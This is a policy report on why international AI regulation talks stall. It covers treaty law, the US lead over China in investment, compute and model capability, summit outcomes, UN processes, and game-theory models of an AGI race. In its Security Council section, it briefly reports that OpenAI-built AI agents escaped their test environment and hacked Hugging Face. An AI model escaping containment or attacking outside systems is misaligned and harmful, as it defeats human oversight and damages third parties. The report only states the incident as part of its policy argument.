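# Why multilateral talks on AI regulation stall when the leading investors will not limit their own lead

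## What is being negotiated, and who holds the lead?

In multilateral talks on AI regulation, many governments try to agree on common rules for artificial intelligence, whether at the United Nations, at international summits or in smaller groups of states. Much of the attention in recent years has gone to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. So far the talks have produced declarations, expert panels and voluntary pledges, but no binding limit on how powerful a model a developer may build.

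Companies in two countries, the United States and China, train nearly all frontier models, and the American companies are ahead. One explanation of the deadlock is that the leading state has the most to lose from a limit, and a limit that leaves it out would do little for everybody else. How far this explanation holds depends partly on how treaties come about and partly on the size of the lead, which is harder to measure than it appears from the headline numbers.

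### From declaration to treaty

Most diplomatic texts on AI are declarations, in which governments state shared aims without legally binding themselves. A treaty is binding and takes more steps. Once negotiators agree on a text, governments sign it. Signing signals that they intend to join and obliges them not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime, but usually does not yet bind them to its terms. Ratification is the formal act by which a state accepts the treaty as law, often after a vote at home. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must agree. The treaty takes effect only when enough states have ratified it, usually a set number and sometimes a list of named countries.

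The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty ran into trouble at almost every step. Diplomats negotiated it in a Geneva conference that works by consensus, and India blocked it there in 1996. Its supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote. The United States and China both signed that year, but neither has ratified. The treaty has still not entered into force because it requires ratification by 44 named states, including these two.

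Consensus here means that no state formally objects. A single government can therefore block a text, and the wording tends to weaken to what the least willing participant will accept. Negotiators could vote instead, as the General Assembly did on the test ban, but adopting a text by vote does not bind the states that voted against it. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. The UN Security Council can impose duties on every UN member, but the United States and China each hold a veto there. Consensus rules therefore explain why particular texts fail, but abolishing them would still leave a leading state free to stay out.

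In *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that at a UN summit in Geneva in July 2026, Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, described agreement among the 193 member states as "almost impossible". Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, thought binding global frameworks were out of reach in the current political climate.

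Leaving a treaty also depends on consent. Under the Vienna Convention, as Finke (2026) explains in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a state may leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties agree. If the treaty has no exit clause, a state generally cannot withdraw unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A "fundamental change of circumstances" can release a state, but only under narrow conditions. Finke suggests that one such change might be a country outside an AI treaty gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members. That is a guess about how the rule would apply, but a leading state would want to know before joining what happens if another country catches up while it is bound.

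### Four kinds of commitment

"An AI agreement" can mean at least four things, and they ask very different amounts of the states that sign.

A government gives up almost nothing by agreeing to principles such as keeping AI safe or under human control, because each government decides for itself what the words require.

A state can agree to share information, such as reports of serious incidents, the results of dangerous-capability tests, or notice that a very large training run has started. Developers lose some secrecy and may worry about leaking their methods, but they can still build whatever they like.

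Safety standards reach further into developers' work, specifying how to test a model or which safeguards it needs. In March 2025, the ITU adopted what it calls the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses). Stokel-Walker found officials at the Geneva summit presenting such standards as the practical place to start while treaties are not an option. ITU standards are voluntary unless a state writes them into its own law. A strict standard could still constrain developers if models that failed its test could not be sold.

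A limit on development is a different sort of promise, since it restricts what a state's companies may build or how fast. Finke examines the most commonly proposed version, a cap on the compute used to train a single model. (Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity behind AI.) The parties would set a ceiling and raise it in steps as agreed conditions were met, and a high enough ceiling would in effect end the treaty. Models would still improve under the cap through better training data and algorithms.

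Much of the design is about rivals. Finke assumes that the NATO states and China sign while some weaker states do not. A member should give four months' notice before leaving, because that is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. If an outsider obtained enough chips and started building, the members would need to be free to respond before it finished. Nothing in this scenario physically stops a member from cheating, and its main reason to comply is that cheating would damage its reputation.

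A leading state can accept principles, information sharing and most safety standards and still be about as far ahead a year later, but it cannot count on keeping that lead if it accepts a limit. The size of the lead therefore matters a great deal, and the several ways of measuring it give different results.

### The money

The gap between the United States and China looks widest in private investment. According to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report*, private AI investment in 2025 reached $285.9 billion in the United States, more than 23 times the $12.4 billion in China. These figures mostly cover what outside investors put into AI companies, and leave out what companies like Google and Alibaba spend from their own revenue. They are also a poor measure of Chinese state funding. According to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*, the comparison is complicated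 by "guidance funds", investment pools that governments in China seed and that then buy stakes in companies.

Capital spending, the money that companies put into buildings and equipment, includes much of what private investment figures miss. In May 2026 the big American technology firms planned to spend as much as $725 billion that year, most of it on equipment for AI data centres, according to The Business Times' *China earns US$500 million per hour from exports supercharged by AI*. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection of roughly $764 billion in capital spending in 2026 for Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle, against about $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. That is a ratio of about seven and a half to one, a third of the ratio for private investment. The projection deserves some caution because it is a bank's forecast reported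 second-hand, covers only nine companies and includes spending on things other than AI. A smaller gap is still plausible, because much of China's AI spending happens inside large firms that never appear in a count of start-up funding.

State funding is smaller than private investment and harder to measure. Stanford HAI counted about $20.4 billion in US government contracts and grants for AI from 2013 to 2024, or about 7% of one year's private investment. European governments committed about $3.7 billion over the same period, including $1.6 billion from the United Kingdom, which has left the EU. The European total covers only contracts, and public records of this kind omit classified programmes. Stanford HAI also lists a $138 billion Chinese state announcement among the events of 2025. Comparing that sum with one year of American investment would be misleading, because the fund is meant to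 raise the money over about two decades, partly from local governments and private investors, and to back other technologies as well.

This spending is not the same as capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the top frontier developers, even though AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year. A country could spend heavily on running chatbots and recommending videos without getting any closer to the frontier.

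### The chips

Compute is a more direct measure of who can train a frontier model, because training one takes a lot of it. Researchers usually count compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a widely used AI chip) that would have the same total peak speed. Stanford HAI estimates that the world total is 17.1 million and has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022.

The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank newsletter that draws on Epoch AI and the US Federal Reserve, puts the American share at 75%, China's at 15%, the EU's at less than 5% and everyone else's at 5%. Epoch AI found a similar split between the two leaders in May 2025, and noted that Germany, Japan and France, once strong in supercomputing, now play marginal roles. In an October 2026 summary on *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI's researchers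 traced chips through customs records and estimated that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

Whether China has 10% or 15% depends on which chips are counted. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and China publishes little. Smuggling and renting both complicate the count. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, and the middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Chinese companies also rent chips in data centres abroad, especially in Southeast Asia, and a count by location assigns those chips to the host country. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter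 on Chinese technology policy, puts rented chips at roughly a fifth of China's supply in November 2026, and at a third of the compute that is fit for training the most advanced models. A US rule of 16 November is intended to cut off this access, though that depends on whether officials enforce it.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total compute, including smuggled and rented chips. One writer added up the supply, another worked backwards from what Chinese models would need, and both arrived at a figure near 2.8 million H100-equivalents. They claim to be right only to within a factor of ten or so. Their figure would be about a sixth of Stanford's world total, though the dates may not line up exactly.

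Within the United States, very few companies own most of the AI hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But most frontier developers rent their chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so ownership figures reveal little about who is training what.

Arguments about the race also cite other national strengths, but most are poor measures of who leads. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that industry uses nearly two-thirds of it and that power can't replace the advanced chips China lacks. Qian also discounts the return of Chinese talent, since 87 of 100 Chinese-born researchers at American AI institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. China's chip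 shortage looks likely to last. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

### The gap in months

A negotiator would most like to know how far ahead the leader's models are. The usual measure is the number of months between the release of the best Chinese model and that of the earliest American model that performed as well. Epoch AI calculates this with an index that combines many benchmarks. Every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a low of four months and a high of 14. Those data end in December 2025, but American models still led the index the following October, when Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place, with Google's close behind.

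US government estimates are similar. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind. CAISI's July *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model from June 2026 was level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a gap of about six months. On cyber tasks alone, it matched an American model from February, a four-month gap, so the national gap varies somewhat by skill.

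Leaderboard rankings change more abruptly. When the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The model did beat the best American ones on one kind of coding test, but it came third on the general ranking by Artificial Analysis, a testing firm. By mid-September, newer models had pushed it down to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

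In October an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence found the top Chinese models 3% behind on LiveBench, a benchmark of questions and puzzles, down from 15% earlier in the year. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) gives the scores as 81.1 for DeepSeek and 83.4 for Anthropic. Seven weeks later Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. Both gaps can be correct, because on a test where the leading models already get most questions right, a large difference in ability produces a small difference in score. Months are the safer unit, although the same number of months contains more progress when the field is moving faster.

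The true lead is probably somewhat larger than seven months. Epoch dates models by their public release, but ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in house for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. The article therefore adds two months to the lead, but this is one author's judgement, and nobody outside the companies can check it.

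ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American developers have about 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones, even counting rented chips. Based on how capability has risen with compute in the past, that alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is about half that, and the think tank attributes the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. If so, Chinese progress depends quite heavily on American progress.

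The same figures can be used to estimate how much lead each doubling of compute provides. Sixteen times is four doublings, so if the relation is steady, each doubling adds a little over three months, and American developers that gave up half their compute would lose about that much of their lead. This estimate is rough and rests on scarce evidence about distillation, but it suggests that a moderate cap would shorten the lead without eliminating it, a much smaller loss than opponents of limits tend to fear.

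### What a limit without the leaders would cover

If every country except the United States and China ratified a cap on training compute, the treaty would cover at most a tenth of the world's AI compute, based on MUFG's figures for national shares. It would cover an even smaller share of frontier training. Poleg calculated in August 2026 that the two leaders account for nearly all the training compute behind the frontier models in Epoch AI's database. The database lists only selected models, but no plausible omission would change that result much. The other states do have some means of pressure, since a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. But their ratification alone would not restrict most frontier development.

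An agreement that included only one of the two countries would not be enough either. If only China joined, the most advanced AI would keep improving much as before, because American companies develop it. If only the United States joined, Chinese developers would have a gap of roughly seven to nine months to close, though this might take them longer than it does now because they would have fewer new American models to learn from. President Trump has treated the prospect of China catching up as a reason not to regulate. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), he has warned that regulation would help China and says that whichever nation leads on AI "wins". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants to slow development and keep advanced chips out of China, but has also written that pacing the technology worldwide "will require cooperation with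 China".

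## How far have the multilateral talks got?

The current round of talks opened in November 2023, when the British government held the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm through misuse or loss of control. They made a modest promise to study the risks together and build "respective" policies, which left each government to decide what, if anything, to do at home. They also backed a scientific review that became the International AI Safety Report. On the second day a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with several leading developers that state institutes would test new models before release. This arrangement was also voluntary, and the institutes had no power to stop a release.

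### Seoul and the companies' promise

The closest thing so far to a limit on frontier AI came from companies at the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai), signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a model's risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. This would be a real limit if anyone enforced it, but each company chooses its own thresholds, judges for itself whether it has crossed them, and risks little more than bad publicity if it changes its mind.

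The leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted a declaration of principles. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU went a little further and agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks before the next summit. The United States signed both texts. China sent officials to the ministers' meeting but did not sign. Governments adopted no shared thresholds at the next summit, and the idea has not appeared in a summit declaration since.

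### The Council of Europe treaty

The first treaty to set general rules for AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed the treaty on the first day. China took no part in the negotiations. According to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, American support for the treaty was one of several Biden-era steps towards international institutions, an approach the second Trump administration seems to have abandoned.

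States that ratify the convention must make sure AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This involves rules on transparency, oversight, risk assessment and remedies for people whose rights a system has violated. States must also consider whether to ban or suspend certain uses of AI, though each state decides which ones.

Negotiators reached agreement by narrowing what the treaty covers. The American delegation had pressed to exclude private companies. Under the compromise, the duties apply in full to public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. When a state joins, it chooses whether to apply those duties directly to other companies or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". States may also exempt activities that protect national security. The treaty does not cover national defence or most research and development on systems that are not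 yet available for use.

Frontier AI falls almost entirely into these gaps, because private companies build it and the training happens before anyone can use the model. A state could ratify the convention and comply fully without slowing any training run. The convention is easier to bring into force than the nuclear test ban, because it needs only five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and no particular country can block it by staying out.

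### Paris and New Delhi

The third summit, the AI Action Summit, took place in Paris in February 2025. About 60 countries, including China, signed a non-binding statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States declined to sign, and Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry.

The United Kingdom also declined, for nearly the opposite reason. Its government complained that the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. British ministers may also have wanted to stay close to Washington, but that is guesswork. The UK has a much smaller AI industry than either leader, and it still refused a text that placed no limits on anyone.

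The United States and China both endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit of February 2026, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Early reports are unreliable on who signed. On 20 February Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told the summit that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. He also complained that too many international forums, including the UN's new dialogue on AI, maintain "a general atmosphere of fear", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). Common Dreams, an American news site, then wrote that the United States would apparently not endorse the declaration, which the hosts did not publish until late on 21 February.

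The list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 endorsers: 90 states, the EU, and IFAD, a UN agency that finances farming in poor countries. The American, Chinese, British and Russian governments are on it. Lower totals in the press come from the first few days. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala brought the count from 88 to 91 by 24 February.

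The declaration's wording helps explain how the Trump administration could reject global governance one day and endorse the text the next. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses the words "risk" or "safety". Governments "take note of" a charter on access to AI and recognise a collection of tools for making AI trustworthy. On security, they recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". Iran and Israel both endorsed the declaration, as did Russia and Ukraine, an indication of how little it requires of governments.

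American diplomats do not seem to have won any late concessions. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that EU officials circulated on 10 February, is almost identical to the final text. If negotiators struck out anything firmer, they did so before then. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister in charge, said on 20 February that there was already a "huge consensus" and that the hosts were only trying to add more names.

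The companies also promised less in New Delhi than they had in Seoul. Organisers announced two voluntary commitments for developers. Under the first, participating companies will help to produce evidence on how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. That evidence is useful to policymakers, but sharing it does not restrict what the companies build.

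Smaller groups of governments have not gone further. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, where the leaders of seven rich democracies adopted nine declarations. The declarations covered protecting children online but left out the G7's own Hiroshima AI Process, which has a framework for companies to report on their AI work. Later that month, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in Washington in favour of AI-led growth. So the Trump administration will sign multilateral texts on AI when it agrees with them.

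### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The talks at the United Nations include far more countries and have taken longer. In September 2024 the member states promised, in a wider agreement called the Global Digital Compact, to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular forum for governments. Spain and Costa Rica then led months of negotiations on resolution 79/325, which set up both. The General Assembly adopted it by consensus in August 2025, so the United States did not block it.

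Governments had to accept a limited resolution to reach agreement. It excludes military uses of AI, asks the panel for reports that inform policy without prescribing it, and makes the forum a place for discussion. The United Nations' official page, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, describes the forum's purpose as discussing cooperation and sharing best practices and lessons. In their CSIS analysis, Caroli and Mande call the outcome a "minimum common denominator". The resolution does not require any government to regulate its developers.

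The two leading investors reacted to it very differently. At a Security Council debate on 24 September 2025, the American representative said that his government totally rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. He also listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations he considered dangers to progress. The UN's summary of the meeting, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, includes both remarks.

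At the same debate, China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, argued that the world urgently needed a consensus on global governance so that AI would be "for good and for all", according to the official Chinese account, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). The UN launched the dialogue the following day. The United States stayed away, while Ma called the resolution "a significant step forward" in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2025).

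Chinese support for the UN process is weak evidence that China would accept a limit. Beijing gives up very little by supporting a forum that cannot bind anyone, and it can benefit from doing so. In the Security Council, Ma condemned "high fences around a small yard", which CSIS takes as a reference to American export controls. CSIS also argues that rules made by international consensus would dilute American influence, and that the Chinese government sees the UN as a way to gain standing while the United States withdraws.

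In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which had previously stayed away, voted against, as did Paraguay. The American objection had no practical effect, because appointing experts takes only a majority and places no duties on anyone.

The dialogue held its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!. This time the United States took part, though only at working level. A White House adviser gave a speech about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty.

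Before the Geneva meeting, the organisers received over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for poorer countries to obtain and use AI. Most of the other groups, which included companies, researchers and campaigners, ranked safety first. This counts against the view that most states want strict rules and one or two leading states block them. Many governments seem to have come to Geneva mainly to get more AI. The ranking suggests that few would put much diplomatic effort into securing a limit, though it does not prove that they would refuse one, since a government can want both more AI and a limit on it.

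Human rights divided the participants too. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI governance based on human rights law. The joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, and neither did the statements of Japan, a US ally, and Türkiye, a NATO member. A post by legal scholars on EJIL: Talk! identified universal access to AI as the one theme on which the dialogue might deliver some commitments.

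The scientific panel presented its first report in Geneva. It warned that by the time policymakers have clear evidence of a danger, it may be too late to act. Its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, still made no policy recommendations, because they thought these would politicise the evidence. Governments will meet again in New York in May 2027. Tanner and colleagues point out that the panel has a three-year term, but the General Assembly has so far authorised no later session.

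### The Security Council in September 2026

The Geneva agenda left out military AI, and few governments there said much about where to discuss AI as a threat to peace. France took the subject to the Security Council in September 2026, when it held the rotating presidency. The meeting on 23 September was the Council's first specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. French diplomats argued that AI also makes expertise in cyber, biological and chemical attacks easier to obtain, and that the matter therefore fell within the Council's remit.

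The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI and would not stifle its growth. "We're leading now over China by a lot, and everyone else," he said in remarks quoted by Arab News, adding that the United States was going to keep it that way. Heads of government rarely connect their country's lead so openly with a refusal to accept international controls. But such a speech is partly for voters at home, and it doesn't establish that the lead was the main reason for the refusal.

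Speaking for the United States at the Council meeting, Kratsios said governments should not respond to rapid progress in AI by halting development or by creating new global structures to restrain it. He also said international dialogue must not drift towards global governance. These remarks appear in dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. Kratsios wanted each country to regulate for its own people, according to Yeni Safak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*.

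He left room for some cooperation, suggesting that international bodies concentrate on sharing best practices. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* quotes him telling the Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, had taken a similar position in June. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) quotes him as "highly skeptical" of supranational bodies but open to working with partners on some security threats.

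The American refusal continued in 2026, but the reasoning behind it had changed somewhat. In 2025 Kratsios had dismissed existential risk as an ideological fixation. In 2026, at least in the passages that reporters quoted, he cited national sovereignty and how little governments understand the technology. If the rest of the speech relied on the same arguments, persuading American officials that the risks are real might not be enough to change their position on limits.

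China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for much more international cooperation. He wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and governments to agree soon on a global framework with broad support. In the military field, he said, they should avoid an arms race and keep the final decision in human hands. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported these proposals in its account of the speech, *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). Fu also attacked "certain major Powers" for trying to keep their technological edge through monopoly.

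None of the proposals in Xinhua's account would restrict how powerful a model a company may build. Fu asked for better regulation, emergency response, and closer alignment of national rules and technical standards, and he gave development the same weight as security. The two governments disagree sharply about the UN's role, but neither publicly proposed a ceiling on frontier AI at this meeting.

The other members were divided as well. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Xinhua report by 尚 and 谭 (2026), summarises several of the speeches. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that AI capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. Taken literally, that would mean slowing development whenever safety research fell behind, but he asked for common rules and a governance mechanism under the UN. Russia's position was closer to the American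 one than to the Chinese one. Its deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide on its own controls, and insisted that any talks be between governments and proceed by consensus.

At the UN Security Council, Britain asked for rigorous testing, more openness from developers and, eventually, "a single set of global principles and standards" (FCDO, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reported that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also asked for common standards. But the meeting was a briefing, where governments state positions but do not negotiate a text. The next day Trump hosted Xi Jinping in Washington, where the two governments pursued a much narrower bilateral arrangement on AI incidents.

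### Military AI and autonomous weapons

Governments discuss military AI in separate meetings, where support from the leading investors has shrunk. The Dutch government held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a non-binding call to action. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, a similar number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint", but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, and the United States and China did not sign.

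Most of the 50 states that declined the voluntary document have no frontier developers to protect. Some may have waited to see what the great powers did. Others have armed forces and may not want to limit their future options.

The UN General Assembly adopted its own resolution on military AI in December 2024, with Russia and North Korea voting against it. Diplomats continued with informal talks in June 2026. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said at the talks that the military use of AI had become an irreversible trend and that his government prioritized preventing risks, according to an account from Fudan University (2026).

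Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, are the only area where governments may now be close to a binding restriction. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called for a legally binding ban by 2026 on those that operate without human control. Governments had by then discussed the matter for 13 years in Geneva, in a forum that decides by consensus.

On 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026). Experts have two years to write the text. Governments left open whether it will be legally binding, which probably made the agreement possible. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Even a strict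 treaty would apply only to autonomous weapons, so a company could still train a model of any size.

### Where the talks stop

The table sorts the main results by the most demanding kind of commitment in each.

| Result | United States | China | Binding? | Most demanding commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed | Signed | No | Sharing information |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | No | Safety standards, as a plan to work on thresholds |
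| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | Several companies signed | One company signed | No | A limit that each company sets for itself |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Signed | Not involved | Yes, for states that ratify | Safety standards, with a choice over private companies |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Refused | Signed | No | Principles |
| UN resolution 79/325, 2025 | Did not block | Supported | No duties on developers | Sharing information |
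| REAIM document, 2026 | Refused | Refused | No | Principles |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | No | Principles |
| Autonomous weapons decision, 2026 | Wants a non-binding result | Did not block | Undecided | Possible limit on a class of weapons |

Governments have agreed on principles many times, and they share some information through the scientific panel and the safety report. They have made less progress on safety standards, which remain voluntary or, in the Council of Europe convention, let each state choose how it treats private developers. No government has accepted an international limit on frontier AI.

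The talks seem to stop before any bargaining over such a limit begins. As far as the public record shows, no government has formally proposed a ceiling on frontier models in any of these forums, so the United States and China have had no draft to reject. This makes the leaders' influence hard to observe. Other governments may hold back because they expect a refusal, or they may not want a limit much themselves. The second explanation would fit the priorities they sent to Geneva and the number of smaller states that declined the REAIM document.

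The American record also shows that being ahead does not by itself stop a government from signing. The United States already had the best models in 2023 and 2024, and it signed all the government texts in the table from those years, none of which would have reduced its lead.

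## When does a leading state gain by refusing limits?

A limit could shrink a leading state's lead, so its government has to compare how well it expects to do inside an agreement with how well it expects to do outside one (its outside option).

Researchers study this comparison with game theory, which reduces a conflict to a few players, the moves open to them and how much each values the possible results. The payoffs in these models are mostly assumptions, but the models help show what a government would have to believe for refusing a limit to make sense. Most of them concern a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people, or to superintelligence, which would be far more capable.

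### When both sides start level

A common argument for racing is that if one country does not build the most powerful AI, its rival will. This treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post that disputes the argument, defines the dilemma as a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer joint restraint to a joint race. A promise of restraint is unreliable in such a game, because each government would want to break it even if it were sure the other would keep it.

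In a stag hunt, or trust game, a state does best to hold back if its rival holds back and to race if its rival races. The name comes from a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligence presents this kind of problem. People who want to race usually assume that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. On those same assumptions, a race could lead to war between great powers or to humans losing control of the AI, so a state that cares about survival should prefer to avoid the race.

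Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, derive a test for which of the two games the players are in. Their model, published by the American research organisation RAND, has two identical countries that each choose a cautious or an accelerated route to AGI. One of them gets there first. If either accelerates, both bear a cost that stands for the risk of catastrophe. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

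(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Here A is the payoff for arriving first, B is the payoff for arriving second, and c is the shared cost. The chance that a cautious country still wins against an accelerating one is x. The left-hand side is a country's expected gain from being the only one to accelerate. If c is larger than this gain, the game becomes a stag hunt.

In an invented example, arriving first is worth 10, arriving second is worth 2, and a cautious country has a 30% chance of beating an accelerating one. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of arriving first from 50% to 70%, a gain of 0.2 × 8, or 1.6.

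| This country | Its rival | Payoff if the shared cost is 1 | Payoff if the shared cost is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Cautious | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Accelerates | Cautious | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| Cautious | Accelerates | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 5.0 | 4.0 |

When the shared cost is 1, a country does better to accelerate whatever its rival does. When it is 2, a country that trusts its rival to be cautious does best by being cautious too. But it still does better to accelerate if its rival accelerates (4.0 against 2.4). This holds however high the shared cost is, because in this model a single racer exposes everyone to the full risk. Two countries that would both prefer caution can therefore end up racing just because each fears the other will accelerate.

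The model gives slightly more reason for hope when the countries choose repeatedly, with some chance in each round that AGI arrives. Restraint is then possible even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided that AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and cautious development brings enough benefit in the meantime. Under those conditions, each country has more to lose if its rival retaliates. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also from RAND, Root (2026) adds risks that accumulate over time and finds that these too could create conditions for cooperation.

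All of this assumes two equal countries, each with a 50% chance of winning if they behave alike. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that unequal payoffs could change the strategies. This is the most important complication for a leading state, which may not prefer joint restraint to a joint race.

### When one side is ahead

Suppose that a state expects a race if it refuses an agreement. It should join if the agreement is worth at least

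(1 − chance of catastrophe) × (chance of winning × value of winning + chance of losing × value of losing)

This is the participation condition. The first bracket is the probability that the race ends without a catastrophe, and the second is the state's expected payoff in that case. A catastrophe has a payoff of zero.

In this hypothetical example, a leading state values an agreement at 1, winning the race at 2, and both losing and catastrophe at 0. With an 80% chance of winning and a 15% risk of catastrophe, it values the race at 0.85 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.36. That is more than 1, so it refuses the agreement. If its chance of winning were only 50%, but its values and its view of the danger were the same, the race would be worth 0.85 and it would join.

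The leader with an 80% chance of winning would join once the risk of catastrophe reached 37.5%, because 0.625 × 0.8 × 2 = 1. It can therefore believe that a race has more than a one-in-three chance of ending in catastrophe and still conclude that refusing is worthwhile.

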